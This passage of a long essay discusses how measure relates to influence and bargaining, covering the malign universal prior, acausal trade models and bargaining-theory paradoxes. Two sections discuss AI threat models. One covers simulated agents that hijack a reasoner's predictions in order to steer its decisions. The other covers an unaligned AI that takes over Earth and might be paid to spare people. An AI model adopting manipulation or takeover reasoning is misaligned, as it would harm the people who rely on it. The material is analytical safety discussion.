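In all these cases, an agent influences only the places where it or its copies exist. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that some agents could also influence universes they never inhabit. His argument concerns measure weighted by description length.

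The influence would work through the predictions of anyone who reasons from the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior. A prior is a set of probabilities that a reasoner holds before seeing any evidence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines the probability that the universal prior gives to a string of data x as

ξ(x) = Σ wᵢσᵢ(x)

Here each σᵢ is a predictor from a very broad class, σᵢ(x) is the probability it gives to x, and its weight wᵢ is 2 to the power −K(i), where K(i) is the length of the shortest program that specifies i. The reasoner keeps the predictors that fit the data and combines their predictions of the next observation according to their weights. If a 500-bit program and a 503-bit program both fit perfectly and disagree about the next bit, the shorter one has eight ninths of their combined weight.

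*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains how agents might take over some of these votes. A very short program can generate a universe in which intelligent life evolves. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. The program also has to specify which part of the universe to read as its prediction, such as one cell at regular intervals. Xu guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to life and the choice of cell might together take about 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000.

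If the inhabitants understand their own physics, they can work out that someone elsewhere may be using their universe as a predictor. They simulate that person's world and make the cell show what the person is about to observe, so their program predicts correctly and keeps its weight. When the person has to make an important decision, the inhabitants switch to false predictions to get the decision they want. For example, they might get the person to write and run a program with the inhabitants' values.

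An honest predictor could simulate the person's own universe, but it must also specify which of the many things in that universe it is predicting, such as the keystrokes of one particular human, and this may take many bits. The inhabitants of the simple universe can work out what to predict themselves, since they are looking for important decisions that someone will make with the prior. They can also focus on reasoners whose programming language makes the inhabitants' universe especially short to describe. Xu guesses that this narrows their targets to between one in a million and one in a billion, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough. Multiplied together, these factors are worth about 30 to 40 bits.

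If this works, greater measure would give agents real influence. Shortening the description of their universe, or of the cell they control, by one bit would double the weight of their predictions. Their values would then shape events in universes where they have no instances.

### Objections to the universal-prior argument

Xu considers several ways the argument could fail. The simplest place to read a universe's output may be one that its inhabitants cannot control, such as a cell that the program reads from the first moment, long before life evolves. Christiano replies that honest predictors also need a complicated way to pick out their data, so the inhabitants only have to do as well as those predictors. Simulating other universes might also take more computation than the influence is worth, though a civilisation with plenty of computing power could spread that computation over many targets.

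Different civilisations would also want different things, and their efforts might cancel out. Xu answers that weight falls so steeply with length that the simplest universe could dominate. Even a hundred equally simple civilisations could each try with 1 per cent probability, and so usually avoid interfering with one another. Cancellation is therefore not inevitable, but these replies depend on a civilisation knowing how many others exist and what they will do.

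A review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* raises a more technical objection. Given enough data from a world that a program can generate, the universal prior is guaranteed to predict as well as any computable predictor. Agents inside the prior therefore lose influence if they keep making false predictions. If their program gives a probability of 1/1,000 to what the reasoner then observes, its weight falls by a factor of 1,000 relative to a predictor that was certain of the correct result. The reviewer concludes that the problem must disappear with enough data, although nobody can calculate how much is enough.

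The guarantee doesn't apply when the predictions affect what happens. A person who acts on a false prediction may never find out what would have happened otherwise. The guarantee also limits only the total error, not when it occurs, so agents could predict accurately for years and then use their influence on a single important decision.

The writer nostalgebraist raised another doubt in 2024, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The inhabitants have to predict what someone will do with the universal prior, yet nobody can compute the prior exactly. The argument therefore requires that understanding the prior well enough to control its output takes less power than using it. One reply was that such differences are common, because algorithms of very different efficiency can solve the same problem. This is plausible for approximate versions of the prior, but it does not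 show that the difference exists in this case.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) explains why he now takes the argument more seriously. He had thought there was no attack to worry about, because if the universal prior gives weight to simulators, a sensible reasoner should too. But the prior does not account for the fact that the reasoner is itself a machine inside the universe. A reasoner using it therefore gives low probability to its data coming from a robot's sensors rather than from, say, the inside of a star, and simulators who target decision-makers would explain why the data do come from there. A reasoner that knew it was running on a computer would already expect such data, so it would not need simulators to explain them.

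Wyeth now thinks the argument isn't obviously flawed, but he lists many conditions it needs. The simulators' universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, because a very late moment may take many bits to specify. Its inhabitants must also care a great deal about other universes and have enormous computing power. Each important decision that passes without interference counts against them. Nobody can run the exact universal prior in our universe, and Wyeth does not know whether the argument applies to the approximations that people could run. He guesses that the prior is probably not malign "in practice".

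A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that a better decision theory might remove the problem. If the simulators bother only with people who would respond to them, a person could adopt a policy of not responding. Another participant objected that a person needs beliefs to work out their situation, and those beliefs come from the prior. To someone whose prior has been taken over, the simulators' false predictions would look like facts about the world.

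Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, believes the universal prior is not essential to the argument and that a more general version is easier to understand. If he is right, objections about the details of the prior may not be enough to answer the underlying worry. But a version without the prior may lose the direct connection with measure, because the prior is what doubles an agent's influence for each bit saved.

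Even if Christiano's argument succeeds, it is little help to someone deciding whether to forget a party or a war. The influence it describes depends on the length of the program that generates a universe and finds an output its inhabitants can control. Forgetting doesn't shorten either part of that program, and a person who forgot how physics works in their universe would be less able to use whatever influence they had.

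## Measure as something to trade with

An agent that cannot act outside its own branches may still get something done in other branches by trading with agents there. An agent with more measure has more to offer, so it can usually ask for more in return. For example, if the builders had more measure, they could put up monuments for the planters in more of reality.

### Agents in separate rooms

In the series of short posts *Acausal trade*, Armstrong (2017) tried to work out how such trade could function. His simplest model has N rooms, and the agent in each room exists with some probability. An agent acts only in its own room and wants to maximise its own utility, but it can give up some of that utility to raise another agent's. The agents never meet or exchange messages, and they may not know how many rooms there are or what the others want. Armstrong keeps N finite because nobody has a clear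 way to rank infinitely many disconnected pieces of a universe. He calls a deal fair if both parties gain the same amount, each measured in its own utility.

Armstrong considers two agents and assumes that helping each other gets steadily harder. An agent that has already raised the other's utility by x gives up its own at a rate of x per further unit, so it gives up x²/2 in total to raise the other's by x. If both agents certainly exist, each should raise the other's utility by 1. Each then gives up 1/2, gains 1 and is 1/2 better off.

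If each agent exists with probability q, an agent knows that it exists but can expect help in return only with probability q. It therefore stops helping when the next unit would mean giving up more than q. It gives up q²/2, expects q² in return, and gains q²/2 on average. If q falls from 1 to 1/2, the gain falls from 1/2 to 1/8. Armstrong calls this a "double decrease", because partners are less likely to exist and those that do exist help less. Doubt about what the partners want, or about whether they will keep their side of the deal, has the same effect.

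If everybody knows that a network is smaller, its members' gains don't necessarily decrease twice. When n + 1 agents certainly exist, and helping one of them does nothing for the others, each gains n/2, so losing a partner reduces each remaining agent's gain by only 1/2. The double decrease returns if one action can help several agents at once, because each sacrifice then produces more benefit in a larger network.

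In this model, an agent benefits from being more likely to exist. Suppose its partner exists with probability 0.4, independently of the agent. If the agent's own probability rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the partner is willing to raise the agent's utility by 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the agent's expected gain triples from 0.08 to 0.24. But the partner's expected gain falls from 0.08 to zero, and it would be negative if the agent were any more likely to exist. Armstrong observes that some agents will join only if they gain by joining, which makes "no trade" their disagreement point. With such partners, an agent that is very likely to exist has to accept less help than the formula gives it.

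### Deals made before anyone exists

Armstrong also considers a bargain in which existence counts directly. He imagines each utility function as a "waiting soul" that negotiates before the universe begins, when nobody knows which agents will exist. Armstrong thinks the best option is to weight each utility by its owner's probability of existing. If every utility function had equal weight instead, an agent with one chance in a billion of existing would count as much as one that was certain to exist, but would suddenly count for nothing if its chance fell to zero.

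Suppose one agent has a 0.8 probability of existing and another has 0.4. The first agent's utility has twice the weight of the second's, so the first gives up at most half a unit of its own utility to raise the second's by one. The second gives up to two units to raise the first's by one. Replacing "probability of existing" with "share of measure" gives the strongest form of the claim that measure is bargaining power.

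However, Armstrong sets such agreements aside because an agent that already exists gains nothing by honouring one. He compares them with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, pays a large prize to anyone who would have handed over $100 on tails. Someone who thinks about this in advance has good reason to become a person who pays, but someone who first hears of the offer after the coin has landed tails would only lose $100 by paying. An agent cannot think in advance about whether it will exist, because it must already exist to think. If you learn that you had an even chance of being born with radically different values, you therefore have no selfish reason to start serving those values.

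Armstrong allows exceptions. An agent might profit from honouring the agreement if a large network of others enforced it, or if the agent suspected it was a simulation run before the real agent existed. The most important exception for measure is modal realism, the view that other possible worlds are as real as ours. If the worlds where you were never born exist, and you care what happens in them, he says that dealing with their inhabitants is just ordinary acausal trade. People who believe in many worlds are in a similar position with respect to other branches. But ordinary trade requires that each party get something back, so the weighting by probability no longer follows automatically.

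Armstrong also tries applying the weights only to agents that do exist, and finds that this improves the relative position of the agents most likely to exist. If the costs and probabilities are the same as before and each agent's existence is independent of the other's, the agent more likely to exist would gain 0.62 on average. The other would lose 1.12 on average, so it would do better to refuse the trade.

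### Two parties who share all the measure

Measure differs somewhat from probability of existence. Under the many-worlds interpretation, an agent that exists on at least one branch certainly exists, and its measure determines how much it can do for others. Measure is also limited, so a larger share for one party may leave less for everyone else.

An invented example shows what follows. Agent A controls a share m of all measure, and agent B controls the rest. On each of its own branches, either agent can do something for the other that costs 1 and brings a benefit of 10. Both weight costs and benefits by measure. If both help on all their branches, then

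A gains 10(1 − m) − m = 10 − 11m

B gains 10m − (1 − m) = 11m − 1

Both gains are positive only if m is between 1/11 and 10/11. If A's share is larger than 10/11, there is too little of B to compensate A for helping everywhere.

A and B can still make a smaller deal. At m = 0.95, B can give A at most 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. A would lose 0.95 by helping B on all of its branches, so it will help on at most 53 per cent of them. B gains overall if A helps on more than about 0.5 per cent. Any share between these limits makes both better off, and they need some way to choose one.

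A standard proposal in bargaining theory is the Nash solution, which selects the deal with the largest product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. It gives these results:

| A's share of measure | A helps on | B helps on | A's gain from trade | B's gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% of its branches | 27% of its branches | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 7.8 | 1.2 |
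| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 1.2 | 7.8 |
| 0.95 | 27% | 100% | 0.25 | 2.5 |

More measure improves A's terms in one sense and worsens them in another. At m = 0.95, A has to help on only 27 per cent of its branches, while B helps on all of its own. But A's branches have so much more total measure that A provides help across 0.25 of all measure and receives it across 0.05, or five units given for each one received. With equal shares the rate was one for one. B's help has become scarce, so under the Nash solution A gives more help for each unit it receives.

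A could do better under a different rule. Under Armstrong's idea of fairness, both parties gain the same amount, so A would help on about 5 per cent of its branches and each party would gain 0.45. Even if A could dictate terms, it couldn't gain more than the 0.5 that B can provide, which is a ninth of what A gained with half of the measure. Under the Nash solution, A's gain from trade is largest when it has only about a sixth of the measure.

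The AI Alignment Forum's page *acausal trade* states that such trade, like ordinary trade, works only if the weaker side can do something worthwhile for the stronger. In this example, some small deal always benefits both sides, however weak B is. But if A had to spend 0.3 on working out what B wanted, the Nash deal at m = 0.95 would leave A worse off than not trading.

The table leaves out what A gets from its own branches without trading. If control of all measure would be worth 100 to A, moving from a half to 95 per cent adds 45 directly, and A loses only about 4 from reduced trade. If full control would be worth only 5, the same move lowers A's total from 7 to 5, so A is better off with half the measure and a capable partner. The two shares are equally good for A when full control is worth about 9.4. An agent should therefore want more measure mainly when it is good at producing what it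 wants by itself, and not for the sake of bargaining.

### Whose weights count

The example assumes that both parties accept the same measure. Suppose instead that A uses squared amplitude and gives its own branches 95 per cent of the weight, while B uses description length and gives A's branches 50 per cent. If A helps on 27 per cent of its branches and B helps everywhere, B now gains about 0.8 instead of 2.5. A's larger share under its own measure means that A gives up more by helping, but it doesn't make the help more valuable to B, so what A can get from B depends on how much weight B gives A's branches.

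If B cares only about what happens on its own branches, A has nothing to offer it. The Alignment Forum's page argues that people quite commonly care about things they can never interact with. That is true, but they may care very little. B may also not use a measure at all and want only that monuments exist somewhere. A can satisfy that wish on a tiny part of its measure, so having more would not help it bargain.

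### When more is worth less

The benefit of 10 in the example stays the same however much help B has already received. Armstrong therefore considers utilities that add up a total particularly easy to trade with, since the other party can make more of the desired thing. Utilities that depend on an average are almost untradable, because extra copies can make the average worse. Utilities with diminishing returns, such as one that counts unique flourishing people and discounts duplicates, fall in between.

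Suppose B wants monuments across a tenth of all measure and has no use for more. A gives up 0.1 to provide them, whether it controls half of the measure or 95 per cent. In return, A can receive up to 5 if it controls half, but at most 0.5 if it controls 95 per cent. With the additional measure, A could offer B only monuments that B doesn't want, and B would have fewer branches on which to give A something in return.

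Diminishing returns also change how agents respond to doubt about who exists. An agent that cares about a total is indifferent between one partner who certainly exists and a 1 per cent chance of a hundred such partners, but an agent that needs only one partner's help should much prefer the certain one. So the shape of an agent's utility function can matter more than the expected measure behind an offer.

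Trade also depends on how well the two agents' aims fit together. Armstrong's ideal trade is between an agent that likes staples and one that likes green things, because both can make green staples with almost no extra resources. An agent that likes blue things would conflict with one that likes green things. Some aims are simple to state, but an agent elsewhere cannot serve them. Armstrong's example is a utility that counts the nodes in a network where every node stores the name of every other, since a second network in a disconnected place would not have the names from the first.

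If two agents want opposite things, more measure can let one of them make larger threats. An agent that wants less green could offer not to destroy green things across its branches, and with more branches it could offer more. Armstrong points out that this kind of extortion is possible only against utilities that someone elsewhere can lower. A reputation for giving in to threats would presumably attract more of them, so it isn't clear that a large measure would make the threats succeed.

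### Prediction and evidence

A and B must each expect that the other will help only if they help too. Armstrong describes how this can fail even when both exist. One agent may correctly conclude that a suitable partner exists, but also foresee that the partner will think agents like the first are rare. The partner then does little, and the first agent has little reason to do more. Measure gives an agent no bargaining power with those that don't expect it to exist, so its visibility to other agents is a separate question from its measure.

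Evidential cooperation in large worlds, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2017, relies less on detailed prediction. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents who reason much as you do but want different things. Under evidential decision theory, you then have the same reason to help them as the two copies had to send each other $3, although these agents only resemble you.

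The evidence that the two agents resemble each other doesn't need to be conclusive, but the agent with more measure needs it to be stronger. Let r be the amount by which A's decision to help raises the probability that B helps. With equal shares, A gives up 0.5 by helping everywhere and could gain 5, so helping is worthwhile if r is above 10 percentage points. At m = 0.95, A gives up about 0.25 under the Nash deal and could gain 0.5, so r must be above 50 percentage points. B gives up 0.05 and could gain 2.5, so its decision needs to raise the probability that A helps by only a little over 2 percentage points.

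Having many partners reduces some of this risk. If each of a million agents independently has a one in ten chance of responding, about 100,000 of them will. But if they all reason alike, they could all make the same mistake about what distant agents want, and adding more partners would not correct it.

Under causal decision theory, which many academic philosophers accept, A has no reason to help agents it cannot affect. Oesterheld suggests that even supporters of this theory might reach something like his conclusion for branches of the quantum state, because the branches share a past. A person who commits to a policy before a split causes their successors in both branches to have it, with no need for influence between the branches.

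Johannes Treutlein later modelled evidential cooperation as a bargaining problem in which agents are unsure of one another's values and circumstances. To reach an outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off, the cooperators must all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities. Treutlein argues against setting the weights just by rescaling everyone's utilities, and considers the Nash solution a natural point that distant agents might converge on. In his examples, too, the gains decline as the agents become less confident that the others exist. On this model, an agent's weight depends on what that agent contributes and on what each party could do without the deal, so a larger measure doesn't automatically bring a larger weight.

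### Paying an AI on another branch

Suppose that on some branches people build a superintelligent AI that does what they want, while on others an AI with an unrelated goal (in the usual example, making paperclips) takes control. Nate Soares and David Matolcsi have disputed whether the people on the first set of branches could offer the AIs on the second something in exchange for leaving humanity alive. Such a trade depends on all of these premises.

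Soares argued in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that bargains of this kind would not save us. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, replied with a specific offer. The successful branches would simulate many societies that are about to build an unaligned AI. Any simulated AI that took over but spared the people would receive ten real planets, and one that harmed them would get at best a computer to run on. An AI that had just taken over a real Earth could not tell whether it was in one of these simulations, so it might leave people one planet in the hope of getting ten.

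How many planets people must offer an AI depends on the measure of the branches where they keep control. Suppose those branches make up a share s of the measure, and people lose control in the rest. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, weighted by measure, gives up one planet in the branches where people lose control and receives n planets in the branches where they keep it. The deal is worthwhile for the AI only if n is greater than (1 − s)/s. If s is 20 per cent, any offer of more than four planets is enough. Ten planets are enough if s is above 1/11, the same limit as in the example of A and B.

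If people also valued planets in proportion to their number and measure, there would be no deal. They would gain one planet on a share 1 − s and lose n planets on a share s, so any offer large enough to attract the AI would be too large for them. Matolcsi accepts that the trade is bad for a total utilitarian. He would still make it because he doesn't want his friends and their children killed, and because to him the first planet of survivors is worth far more than ten additional planets in a universe that already has plenty.

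#### How much of the measure survives

Soares thinks that s could be extremely small. A 20 per cent chance, in someone's estimation, that humanity keeps control doesn't imply that it keeps control on 20 per cent of the branches. Much of the uncertainty may be about how hard the problem is, which is the same on every branch, like the digit of π that the sleeper had to guess. Soares suspects that the outcome is "grossly overdetermined", though nobody knows in which direction. If success on a doomed branch would have required 75 even-odds quantum events to turn out differently, the successful branches have about 2⁻⁷⁵ of the measure, or one part in 4 × 10²². Soares estimates that people on the successful branches would then struggle to buy a single star for those on the doomed ones, even if they spent everything they had.

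Matolcsi answers that the world is more chaotic than this. A war could stop chip production, for example, or a government could legalise a technology that changes who works on the problem. Another commenter argues that if Soares's existence reduces the risk by even one part in ten billion, and quantum chance could have affected whether he was born, then chance can change the risk by at least about 10⁻¹⁰, which is far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Even if chance over ten years affected only whether he lost a week's work to illness, the same reasoning would give a difference of about one part in ten trillion.

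This is a good argument against a figure as small as 2⁻⁷⁵ for branches that separated decades ago. Soares largely accepts it for those branches, since 50 years is enough for different people to be born. For branches that separated only a few years before the end, his best guess is still that more than 75 events would have to change. He is also more doubtful that people on distant branches would spend resources to save us, since they would have enormous numbers of other lost populations to consider. Matolcsi replies that only the ratio of saved worlds to lost ones matters. He seems to be right about the arithmetic, because 1 − s already includes the lost populations. But the arithmetic doesn't settle whether people would spend as much to save strangers as to save versions of themselves.

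The same ratio can be used to answer an objection about the variety of AIs. Soares remarks that people might survive on 1 per cent of branches while paperclips win on another 1 per cent, giant gold obelisks on another, and so on. The survivors would have to guess what each AI wanted, and the variety would make this harder. But they wouldn't have to give up more planets in total. If there were 99 kinds of AI with 1 per cent each, giving each kind slightly over one planet would take slightly over 99 planets, the same as for a single kind with 99 per cent.

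A much less extreme value of s could still be a problem, because sparing people might delay an AI's expansion into space. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's estimate that a year's delay puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. He thinks the loss could be as high as one part in a hundred million if alien civilisations are also expanding. If the successful branches have a billionth of the measure of the lost ones, compensating an AI for a year's delay would take a fifth of everything the survivors have on the lower estimate, and ten times that total on the higher one. Matolcsi concedes that the trade becomes difficult at about one in a billion.

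#### Simulations and promises

The number of simulations matters much less than Matolcsi's original presentation suggests. Soares says it adds nothing, and other commenters agreed that the deal depends on how likely the AI was to win and how much it would receive. One pointed out that an AI that won could run simulations to cancel the humans' simulations. Matolcsi accepts that for an AI that maximises expected utility, a million simulations that each offer ten planets are equivalent to one prediction backed by ten million planets. He would run them anyway, in case the first AI to take over reasons differently. More simulations may change how an AI estimates its own location, but they don't give the survivors more planets to offer.

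Even a large share of measure would be useless for trade if the survivors chose not to hand over any resources. Soares guesses that they would rather spend the resources on a good future of their own, and that one large flourishing universe might be worth more than two small ones. Matolcsi wants to promise the resources now because he worries that his later self, a million years on and with his friends safe, will no longer see the point of giving them up. A commenter objected that this is only one agent telling another what to do, like a child who vows to spend all his adult money on comic books. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well honour such a vow if it cost only a hundred-millionth of his money. The commenter doubted that even this fraction would seem small to people who could put all their resources towards what they ultimately valued.

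Matolcsi doesn't think the scheme is a dependable defence. An AI might ignore arguments about simulations, or kill a great many people while taking control, and he thinks building an AI that escapes human control would still be a terrible idea. Soares also expects others to make the AI offers. AIs on other branches could propose trades for something else, and aliens might trade with the AI for stored records of the minds of people it had killed. What happened to those minds would then depend on what the aliens wanted.

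## Whether copies that merge or become easier to find bargain better

In the trades described so far, all of an agent's branches counted as one party. If its instances count as separate parties instead, acting as one might help or hurt them. Someone who forgets things to become "more real" may hope that it helps. Instances that lose the memories distinguishing them form a uniform coalition, which distant agents might find more easily and offer better terms. Whether this works depends on how bargainers count a group and what they need to know about it.

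### How the Nash solution counts bargainers

The mathematician John Nash described a bargaining problem in 1950 by the combinations of utility that the parties could reach together and the disagreement point. He wanted a rule for choosing an agreement that would meet four conditions:

- no other possible agreement is better for one party without being worse for another;
- parties in interchangeable positions get the same;
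- removing options that the rule would not have chosen makes no difference;
- changing the units or the zero point of anyone's utility makes no difference.

The only rule that meets all four is to choose the agreement with the largest product of gains, which is the rule that set the terms between A and B. If two people divide a pie into shares x and 1 − x, and each one's utility is their share, the product x(1 − x) is largest when each gets half.

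The Nash bargaining solution doesn't depend on the units of each agent's utility, so an agent that multiplies all its utilities by a thousand because it has a thousand times the measure gets the same agreement. Measure affects the result only if it changes what the parties can do for each other. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes Alice and Bob dividing 100 tokens, each worth a cent to Alice and $10 million to Bob. If they can only divide the tokens, the Nash solution gives them 50 each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. If Bob can also pay Alice, he takes all the tokens and gives her $500 million. Agents on separate branches can't pay each other, so their bargain may not reflect how much more one of them has at stake.

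Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, drops the condition about interchangeable parties. The rules that remain give the two sides different weights, and he shows that these are precisely the rules one gets by replicating the two sides and applying the ordinary Nash solution to everyone. In a simple case, p people on one side would each enjoy x, and q people on the other would each enjoy 1 − x. The product of their gains is xᵖ(1 − x)^q, which is largest at

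x = p/(p + q)

With two people against one, x is 2/3. With 999 against one, it is 99.9 per cent.

This looks like a good reason to want more instances. It applies even to instances that share U, because they don't have to divide what their side wins. If they all want forests to exist anywhere, a new forest counts in full for each of them.

### The joint-bargaining paradox

The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that joining forces can weaken a group's bargaining position. Suppose three people must agree on how to divide a pie, each can veto any division, and each person's utility equals their share. The Nash solution gives each of them a third. If two of them merge into one bargainer, that bargainer gets half the pie and the outsider gets the other half. Each member of the pair then has a quarter instead of a third, while the outsider's share rises from a third to a half.

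The loss is larger for larger groups. Nine separate bargainers facing one outsider get nine tenths of the pie between them, but only half if they merge. According to Vidal-Puga's *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (2005), the economists Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues explain this loss by saying that each separate bargainer has a "right to talk", and that a merger reduces several such rights to one.

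Chae and Heidhues also proposed a general solution for bargaining between groups. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, show that if p groups divide a pie under this solution, each member of a group of size c gets 1/(pc) of it. A member of the merged pair gets 1/(2 × 2) = 1/4, so the paradox remains. Chae and Heidhues (2001), in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, accept this for "pure" bargaining, in which nobody gains anything unless everybody agrees. They show that forming a group can benefit its members in other situations.

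Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, let size count. In each of their solutions, a group of c members has bargaining power proportional to c^α, where α is a constant that is zero or more. Applied to a pie that a merged group divides with one outsider, this gives the following shares:

| α | Share of a merged pair | Share of a merged group of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
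| 1/2 | 59% | 75% |
| 1 | 67% | 90% |
| 2 | 80% | 99% |

If α = 1, merging doesn't change what the members get. They lose by merging if α is below 1 and gain if it is above 1. Chae and Moulin's conditions allow all three cases, so they don't determine whether merging benefits the members.

Vidal-Puga's repair changes a model of how people negotiate. In his earlier model, each group chooses a representative with a proposal, and every group's proposal is equally likely to go to a final vote. In the new version, that chance is proportional to the group's size. He tries both versions on an example in which two people consider joining forces against a third. When the two can produce 2 by themselves, joining lowers each one's payoff from 1.135 to 1.125 with equal chances, but raises it to 1.167 with proportional chances. When they can produce 2.5, joining raises each one's payoff from 1.219 to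 1.25 in both versions. Vidal-Puga (2012), the published version, reports that the repair removes the paradox in all convex games, meaning those in which a newcomer adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one.

This repair, which weights groups by size, lets a person gain by forming a group with someone who contributes nothing. Suppose two people can produce 1 together and nothing separately, so they get a half each. If one of them forms a group with a third person who contributes nothing, that group gets two thirds. Vidal-Puga defends this result by arguing that someone who contributes nothing may still have bargaining power. But if distant agents bargained this way, an agent could improve its terms by making idle copies of itself, which would give its partners a reason to reject the rule.

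The paradox also depends on what joining a coalition involves. Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* describes earlier work with Watanabe in which the members of a coalition sign a contract to pool and divide their winnings, but still bargain as individuals. If everyone's utility is proportional to their money, such a coalition doesn't change the shares, so three people still get a third each.

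### Which model fits instances that never meet

A model in which a surplus can be divided only if everyone consents is a poor fit for instances on different branches. Suppose the planters are trading with builders on many branches, and the builders on one branch refuse to take part. The planters lose the monuments on that branch but can still trade with the others. Bargaining theory offers less guidance when some parties can trade without the rest. Ray and Vohra (2025) write that there is no widely applicable account of how a group would divide a surplus when smaller coalitions within it have options of their own.

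Chae and Heidhues's *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining* may be a closer model. Their main example is two cable television operators in separate markets, each negotiating with broadcasters to carry their signals. Merging can increase the operators' bargaining power, although they never competed with each other. Chae and Heidhues (2003) use a similar argument in *Buyers' Alliances for Bargaining Power* to explain why small and medium-sized firms often form buying cooperatives. Instances on different branches are also in separate markets. But merging lets the cable operators decide both negotiations together, and instances that run the same decision procedure already do this, so they wouldn't need to lose any memories to get the advantage.

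If distant agents did treat a merged group as a single bargainer, its members would want to separate. *Bargaining and membership*, by Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, studies groups whose members can leave and negotiate alone. In the example of nine against one, each merged member gets 1/18 of the pie. If one left, there would be three bargainers. The one who left would get 1/3, and the other eight would get 1/24 each. Instances that share U may not care which of them holds the winnings, but they should still want to leave, because one departure raises their combined share from a half to two thirds. If they all reason alike and all leave, together they get nine tenths.

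Much therefore depends on how distant agents count. An agent that counts instances will get the same number whether or not the instances remember a party. An agent that counts distinct utility functions will give more weight to a varied group than to a uniform one. It would count nine instances of the form U + αᵢ as nine claimants who all want U, but as only one claimant if they forgot their αᵢ. An agent that considers only what it can obtain will ignore both numbers and look at the measure of the branches on which it gets help.

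That last approach seems the most natural for agents who have no common institution to give them seats. In the trade between A and B with equal shares of measure, counting A as ten bargainers wouldn't change the Nash deal, because both sides would still help on all their branches. Counting A as a thousand bargainers would reduce its help to 11 per cent of its branches, and B's gain would fall from 4.5 to about 0.05. A could still do as much for B as before, so it is hard to see why B would accept the count. Counting bargainers this way would also be hard, since branches have no definite number.

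### A simple function for distant partners

The commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought being easier to find was more promising than having more copies. Distant agents have to work out by reasoning alone who else exists and what they want, an ability the commenter called "logical sight". This reasoning takes effort, so an agent with simple values may get offers that a more complicated agent would not. The commenter agreed that simplicity has some value for this reason, but did not think an agent had to forget anything to get that benefit.

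The instances could first bargain "nearby", among versions of themselves similar enough to predict one another easily. They would agree on a simple joint utility function and act on it when dealing with distant agents, to whom they would look as if they had simplified themselves. Each instance would keep its memories and continue to pursue its own αᵢ locally.

The commenter expected the joint function to differ from U, partly because a compromise includes some of what each party wants. Suppose three instances have equal weights. One values each concert at 3 more than U does, another values each garden at 3 more, and the third has no special tastes. The weighted average of their utilities is U plus 1 for each concert and 1 for each garden, whereas three instances that had forgotten their tastes would present U. The weights also need not stay equal. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*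 suggests that agents who share a joint utility function could compensate each other with weight, so the music lover might accept less weight in one matter for more in another. If concerts and gardens made the function too hard for strangers to work out, the instances might agree to leave both out and pursue those interests at home.

Another reason is strategic. In Imai's main example, three people divide a sum of money. The first person's utility is proportional to the money they get. Each of the other two has utility equal to the square root of their share, so extra money is worth less to them the more they have. The Nash solution gives the first person half and the others a quarter each. If the other two send a single representative who also has square-root utility, they get only a third between them. But they can sign a contract that gives one of them an amount proportional to the square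 of the pair's winnings. That member's utility is then proportional to the pair's winnings, and no deal is possible without that member's consent. The first person now faces a tougher bargainer, and the pair gets two thirds of the money, enough to leave both members better off than when they bargained separately.

Instances might likewise gain by presenting a utility function that none of them has. Imai's contract works because it is binding and the outsider knows about it. If a distant agent could see the instances' real preferences, and could see that they hadn't committed to act on the tougher ones they presented, it would have no reason to give them more.

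### Whether outsiders could predict it

The commenter's proposal would save distant agents little effort if they had to reconstruct the whole negotiation. They would need to predict which function the instances would choose and whether each instance would act on it even when its own αᵢ gave it a reason to do something else. With a simple agent, they would only need to know what it wants.

Predicting the function may be fairly easy, because individual tastes tend to cancel out. Suppose 10,000 instances each have an independent taste that is equally likely to add 1 or −1 to the value of a garden. The average of these tastes will typically be about 1/√10,000 = 0.01 from zero, so a distant agent can ignore gardens without knowing how each instance feels about them. Tastes that nearly all the instances share don't cancel, but a distant agent would have to learn about those even if the instances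 had forgotten what made them different from each other.

Predicting whether the instances will comply is harder, but small errors may not matter. Suppose a partner gives up 1 unit of value to help the instances and expects help worth 10 in return. If personal projects lead 5 per cent of the instances, by measure, to break the agreement, the expected return falls to 9.5, still far more than the partner gives up. A perfectly predictable agent would have a significant advantage only in deals that were barely worthwhile.

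Forgetting also probably doesn't make a person much easier to predict. If a person's memory of a party has no effect on how they trade, a distant agent can already leave it out of its model. Erasing a memory that does have an effect could do harm, as it could among the Kang supporters. A person who has forgotten the party still has the rest of a human mind, so forgetting would make only an agent as simple as the glyph beings much easier to predict.

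Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, argues that agents can predict each other without detailed simulations. If one civilisation simulates another that is simulating the first, the simulations may never end. He thinks it is much cheaper for each to write a proof about the other, and one of his tools is a short theorem called Payor's Lemma. Let x be the statement that both civilisations keep an agreement, and let ☐x mean that x is provable. Suppose that both have adopted policies that make the following true:

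☐(☐x → x) → x

In words, they keep the agreement if they can prove that its being provable would be enough for them to keep it. The proof that they do keep it is as follows:

1. If x is true, then "☐x → x" is true as well, by ordinary logic. Any proof of x can therefore be extended to a proof of "☐x → x", which gives ☐x → ☐(☐x → x).
2. Combining this with the policies gives ☐x → x.
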